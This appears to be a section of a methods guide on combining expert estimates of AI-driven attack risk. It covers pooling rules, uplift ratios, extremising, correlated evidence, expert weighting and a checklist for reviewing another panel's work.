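A government agency whose secret files show how far past plotters got could turn those cases into calibration questions for cleared specialists who hadn't worked on them. These questions would relate more directly to how real attackers perform than any laboratory trial does. But there may be too few cases to separate good judges from lucky ones, and a company assessing its own model might never learn who had scored well.

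## Combining the estimates and reporting the result

Even when the experts' weights are fixed, the method of averaging their estimates can greatly change a panel's result. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is about 2.2 percent, 22 times the median and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers' product), which are both 0.1 percent. Cutting the highest expert's weight from 20 to 1 percent, and sharing the rest equally, would lower the arithmetic mean only sixfold, to about 0.37 percent.

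### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean suits an organiser who thinks one of the experts is right but can't tell which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on this ground. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of an attack is 2.2 percent, and nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that the highest estimate is correct.

The geometric mean suits a panel where everyone knows something and each answer is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Multiplying the answers lets such errors cancel. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives nearly the same result when all the probabilities are small.

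One very low answer can sharply lower the geometric mean. If the lowest expert had said one in a billion instead of one in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall from 0.1 to 0.016 percent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others answered.

The geometric mean can also understate the total when organisers pool each risk separately and then add up the results. Suppose two porters both think students have about a 1 percent chance of reaching the clock. One gives the staircase 1 percent and the scaffolding 0.01 percent, and the other gives the reverse. The geometric mean is 0.1 percent for each route, or 0.2 percent in total, which is about a fifth of either porter's total. The arithmetic means add up to the right total. Organisers who prefer the geometric mean should work out each expert's total first and then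 pool the totals.

One commenter on the essay points out that medians and averaged log odds have beaten the arithmetic mean for yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a good reason to use those rules for everyday questions, but finding out which rule works best for one-in-a-thousand events would require forecasts of thousands of such events.

Another reader imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10, so the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100 and a ticket looks like a good buy. A reply describes a case where the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate how likely someone is to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19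 virus, and says 1 in 10. The estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula for combining them can distinguish the two, and the organisers have to read the experts' reasons.

Taking the median of the experts' estimates limits the effect of one confused expert, but it can also hide a high estimate from the one expert who checked the evidence. Organisers who use the median should therefore also report any high estimate whose reasons the other experts couldn't refute.

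### Averaging percentiles or distributions

When experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks, organisers can average their 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles separately, as IDEA panels usually do. Or they can average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, which produces a distribution called a linear pool.

Cooke and colleagues show the difference with two experts whose 90 percent intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives an interval from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the truth to lie, while averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two experts' own ranges. The probability that the number exceeds 8 is about 50 percent with averaged distributions and less than 5 percent with averaged percentiles.

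The two methods also produce curves with different shapes. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two bell curves both ways. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps, while averaging the percentiles gives a single hump with generally thinner tails. Thin tails are a serious drawback when officials want to know how bad an attack could be.

One argument for averaging percentiles is that averaging probabilities produces ranges that are too wide when every expert is well calibrated, as *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains. But if the experts' ranges are too narrow, which is the usual fault, averaging percentiles can also produce ranges that are too narrow. The same paper proposes a compromise between the two methods, though organisers would need questions with known answers to decide how close it should be to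 each one.

In Hemming and colleagues' Great Barrier Reef study, 90 percent intervals from averaged percentiles contained the truth 77 percent of the time in the typical group, compared with 85 percent for equally weighted distributions. Two questions whose true answers were zero caused some of the misses. Adjusting for them changed the figures to 76 percent for averaged percentiles and 90 percent for equally weighted distributions.

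Best guesses need care too. SaferAI's experts gave the value they thought most likely, and Murray and colleagues point out that averaging such values across experts and factors is statistically unsound. They first fitted a curve to each answer. For quantities, the mean of that curve is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest are the ends of the fitted curve. If an expert's curve runs from $1 million to $21 million and peaks at $2 million, the mean is $5 million. A panel that used the best guess would miss more than half of the expected damage.

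### Averaging uplift

Suppose one expert thinks AI raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, and another thinks it raises it from 1 to 2 percent. Their ratios are 10 and 2, with a mean of 6. But the mean baseline is 0.505 percent and the mean with AI is 1.05 percent, so the ratio of the means is only about 2.1. The ratio of the means weights each expert's ratio by their baseline, and the second expert's baseline is a hundred times the first's.

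If the first expert did much better on the calibration questions and gets 90 percent of the weight, the weighted means are:

baseline: 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

with AI: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

Weighting by performance raises the ratio of means to about 2.7 but cuts the added risk by two-thirds, from 0.55 to 0.18 percentage points. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that the estimated uplift had risen or fallen, depending on which measure it used.

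| What the official wants to know | Figure to use | Equal weights | 90% on the first expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the risk with AI above a fixed limit? | Mean chance with AI | 1.05% | 0.29% |
| How much is it worth spending to prevent the added risk? | Difference between the means, multiplied by the harm | 0.55 points | 0.18 points |
| By what factor has the panel's own estimate of the risk grown? | Ratio of means | 2.1 | 2.7 |
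| By what factor should we multiply a baseline from another source? | Mean ratio | 6 | 9.2 |

The last row applies only if the experts' ratios don't depend on their own baselines. An expert who expects AI to add a fixed number of attacks would give a smaller ratio if the baseline were higher.

The mean ratio also treats increases and decreases inconsistently. If a safeguard exactly reversed the effect of AI, one expert would say it cut the risk to a tenth and the other would say to a half. The mean of those ratios is 0.3, a 3.3-fold reduction, but the same experts' mean increase was sixfold. The geometric mean is about 4.5 in both directions, which is why Cooke and colleagues use it to average ratios. The geometric mean better summarizes what experts typically think AI does. But if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, multiplying a baseline by 4.5 understates the expected risk.

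Published uplift figures are calculated in different ways. SaferAI's figure is a ratio of means. Murray and colleagues calculate the ranges around it by dividing the middle half of the estimates with AI by the mean baseline, so the ranges leave out uncertainty about the baseline. The fivefold increase in the 2025 survey on AI and epidemics is a ratio of medians. Comparing the two figures directly would require the individual answers.

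### Recalibrating and extremising

Organisers sometimes adjust a pooled probability to correct an error they have seen in earlier forecasts, which is called recalibration. Extremising is the kind that pushes the probability away from 50 percent. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, describe a common formula, which amounts to raising the odds to a power:

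new odds = (old odds)^γ

A γ above 1 pushes the probability away from 50 percent, and a γ below 1 pulls it back.

Pooled forecasts can be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts forecast the next toss of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one earlier toss come up heads, so each puts the chance of heads at two-thirds. That is also the right combined forecast if both saw the same toss. If they saw different tosses, the combined forecast should be three-quarters, but every ordinary average still gives two-thirds.

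The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) recommends plain averaging for people who work closely together and stronger methods for people with separate sources. Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremising, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). The same is largely true of a Delphi panel that has discussed its evidence.

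The formula can badly distort probabilities near zero. With γ = 1.5, it lowers 40 percent to about 35 percent, a change few officials would notice, but it lowers 0.1 percent to about 0.003 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the original. It also turns a fivefold uplift, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, into an elevenfold one.

Extremising may even push the estimate in the wrong direction. The formula treats 50 percent as the starting point, but nobody starts out thinking a catastrophic attack next year is that likely. Suppose two experts both start from 0.01 percent, and separate pieces of evidence lead each of them to 0.1 percent. Each piece multiplied the odds by ten, so together they justify about 1 percent. Extremising the pooled 0.1 percent gives 0.003 percent, about 300 times too low. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar example with larger numbers, in which two experts who start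 at 10 percent and separately reach 25 percent should together reach 50 percent.

Organisers would also struggle to find the right γ. Han and Budescu fitted it to forecasts of euro zone inflation. For two forecasters who answered the same question in early 2001, the best values were 0.62 and 3.91, and calculating them required the actual inflation rate. Widening experts' ranges for quantities is easier to defend, because ten or twenty calibration questions can show that those ranges are far too narrow. Without a comparable record for rare events, an uplift panel should leave its pooled tail probabilities as they are.

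### When experts share their evidence

A second expert who relies on the same evidence as the first adds little. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred experts are worth just under two independent ones. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* offers a formal way to allow for such dependence and finds that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to it.

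A large panel's estimate can look more certain than it is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each group's median. The interval indicates how much the median might change if the organisers drew other experts from the same pool. Inviting more experts would narrow the interval, even if they had all read the same misleading paper.

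Agreement after feedback can mislead in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters gave a notably narrower range of estimates for the risk of an outbreak after they saw the Active Site result and one another's answers, but their new evidence was a single trial.

Organisers can ask each expert which evidence influenced them most, then recalculate the mean with experts who name the same source counted as one. Suppose six of nine experts cite the same trial and say 1 percent, while the other three each cite a different source and say 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 0.7 percent, or about 0.33 percent if the six count as one. The best figure probably lies in between, because six people who read the same trial still interpret it separately. The organisers should therefore report both means.

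The factors in a risk model can be related too. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current models assume independent factors, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. SaferAI's ransomware scenario has ten factors, which form 45 pairs. Asking experts to estimate a correlation for each pair could easily add more uncertainty than it removes, so a simpler model may be better.

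### From the answers to a report

An organiser who picks the pooling rule after seeing the answers could report either 0.1 or 2.2 percent from the same five experts and defend either figure. Organisers should therefore write down the pooling rule, the formula for the weights and any cutoff before they see the target answers. Users of the classical model often agree in advance to adopt whichever combination scores best on the calibration questions.

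The plan should also cover how to handle answers of zero. Replacing one expert's zero with one in a million instead of one in a billion makes the geometric mean of five estimates about four times as large.

Once the answers are in, the organisers should compute the result with both equal and performance weights and keep the pooling rule the same, so that nobody confuses the effects of the two choices. They can also try a compromise, such as partial weights:

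weight = λ × performance weight + (1 − λ) / n

With λ = 0.5, every expert on a panel of five keeps at least 10 percent of the weight, however badly they scored.

Another compromise is to exclude only clear failures and weight everyone else equally. The common cutoff of 0.05 for the calibration score is too strict for this because it would have removed 35 of the 58 people in the Great Barrier Reef study. A cutoff of 0.001 would remove the porter's Expert B, whose 90 percent intervals missed seven of ten true values, but keep Experts A and C.

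The table applies these options to the five estimates from the start of this example. The assumed performance weights, from the lowest estimate to the highest, are 10, 20, 40, 25 and 5 percent. The last row assumes that the expert who said 10 percent clearly failed the calibration test.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| Performance | 0.79% | 0.09% |
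| Half equal, half performance | 1.5% | 0.09% |
| Equal, without the highest expert | 0.28% | 0.03% |

Some organisers instead trim the panel by dropping the highest and lowest answers to the target question. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, cites evidence that trimming can improve calibration. Trimming this panel would give an arithmetic mean of 0.37 percent. But trimming removes experts for their views on the attack, regardless of their track record, so it can easily discard a warning.

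Next, the organisers should drop each expert in turn, then each calibration question, and recalculate the weights every time. For a panel of ten with ten questions, this takes only twenty runs. In the example with equal weights, dropping one expert gives an arithmetic mean between 0.28 and 2.8 percent and a geometric mean between 0.03 and 0.32 percent, depending on which expert is dropped. Both ranges span a factor of ten, so switching to the geometric mean doesn't make this panel's result more stable.

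The published result should show each expert's baseline, estimate with AI, and reasons, identified by a code letter. Readers can then combine the estimates using a different rule, and can see whether the expert who said 10 percent had new evidence or had misread the question. If the reasons are secret, the organisers should at least say so.

Finally, the organisers should state whether any of these choices changes the decision. If the official's limit is 1 percent a year, the equal-weight mean of 2.2 percent exceeds it but the performance-weighted mean of 0.79 percent doesn't. The difference comes almost entirely from one expert, so the official would do better to check that expert's evidence than to argue about formulas. If the limit were 5 percent, every figure in the table would be below it and the choice of weights wouldn't affect the decision.

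Jackson and colleagues point out that different decisions need different kinds of evidence. Setting a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds, while choosing which safeguard to build first may need only a ranking. Two analyses can disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Many risk models cover only some of the ways an attack could happen, so their totals are closer to lower bounds. A total just below the limit is therefore weak evidence that the risk is acceptable.

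### Reviewing another panel's work

A reviewer needs the individual answers for most of these checks, so the first thing to ask for is an anonymous copy of them.

| Fault | How it shows up |
|---|---|
| The organisers chose the rule after seeing the answers | There is no dated plan, and the report gives one pooled figure without alternatives |
| One expert dominates the mean | The mean is far above the median and falls severalfold without the highest answer |
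| The median hides a warning | The report omits the highest estimate or the reasons for it |
| The organisers averaged percentiles | The combined range covers values that no expert thought likely |
| The organisers mixed up ratios | Dividing the pooled risk with AI by the pooled baseline doesn't give the reported uplift |
| The organisers extremised a small probability | The pooled figure is well below what nearly every expert said |
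| The experts share their evidence | Most of the written reasons cite the same trial or paper |
| The weights are unstable | A different expert comes out on top when the reviewer drops one calibration question |
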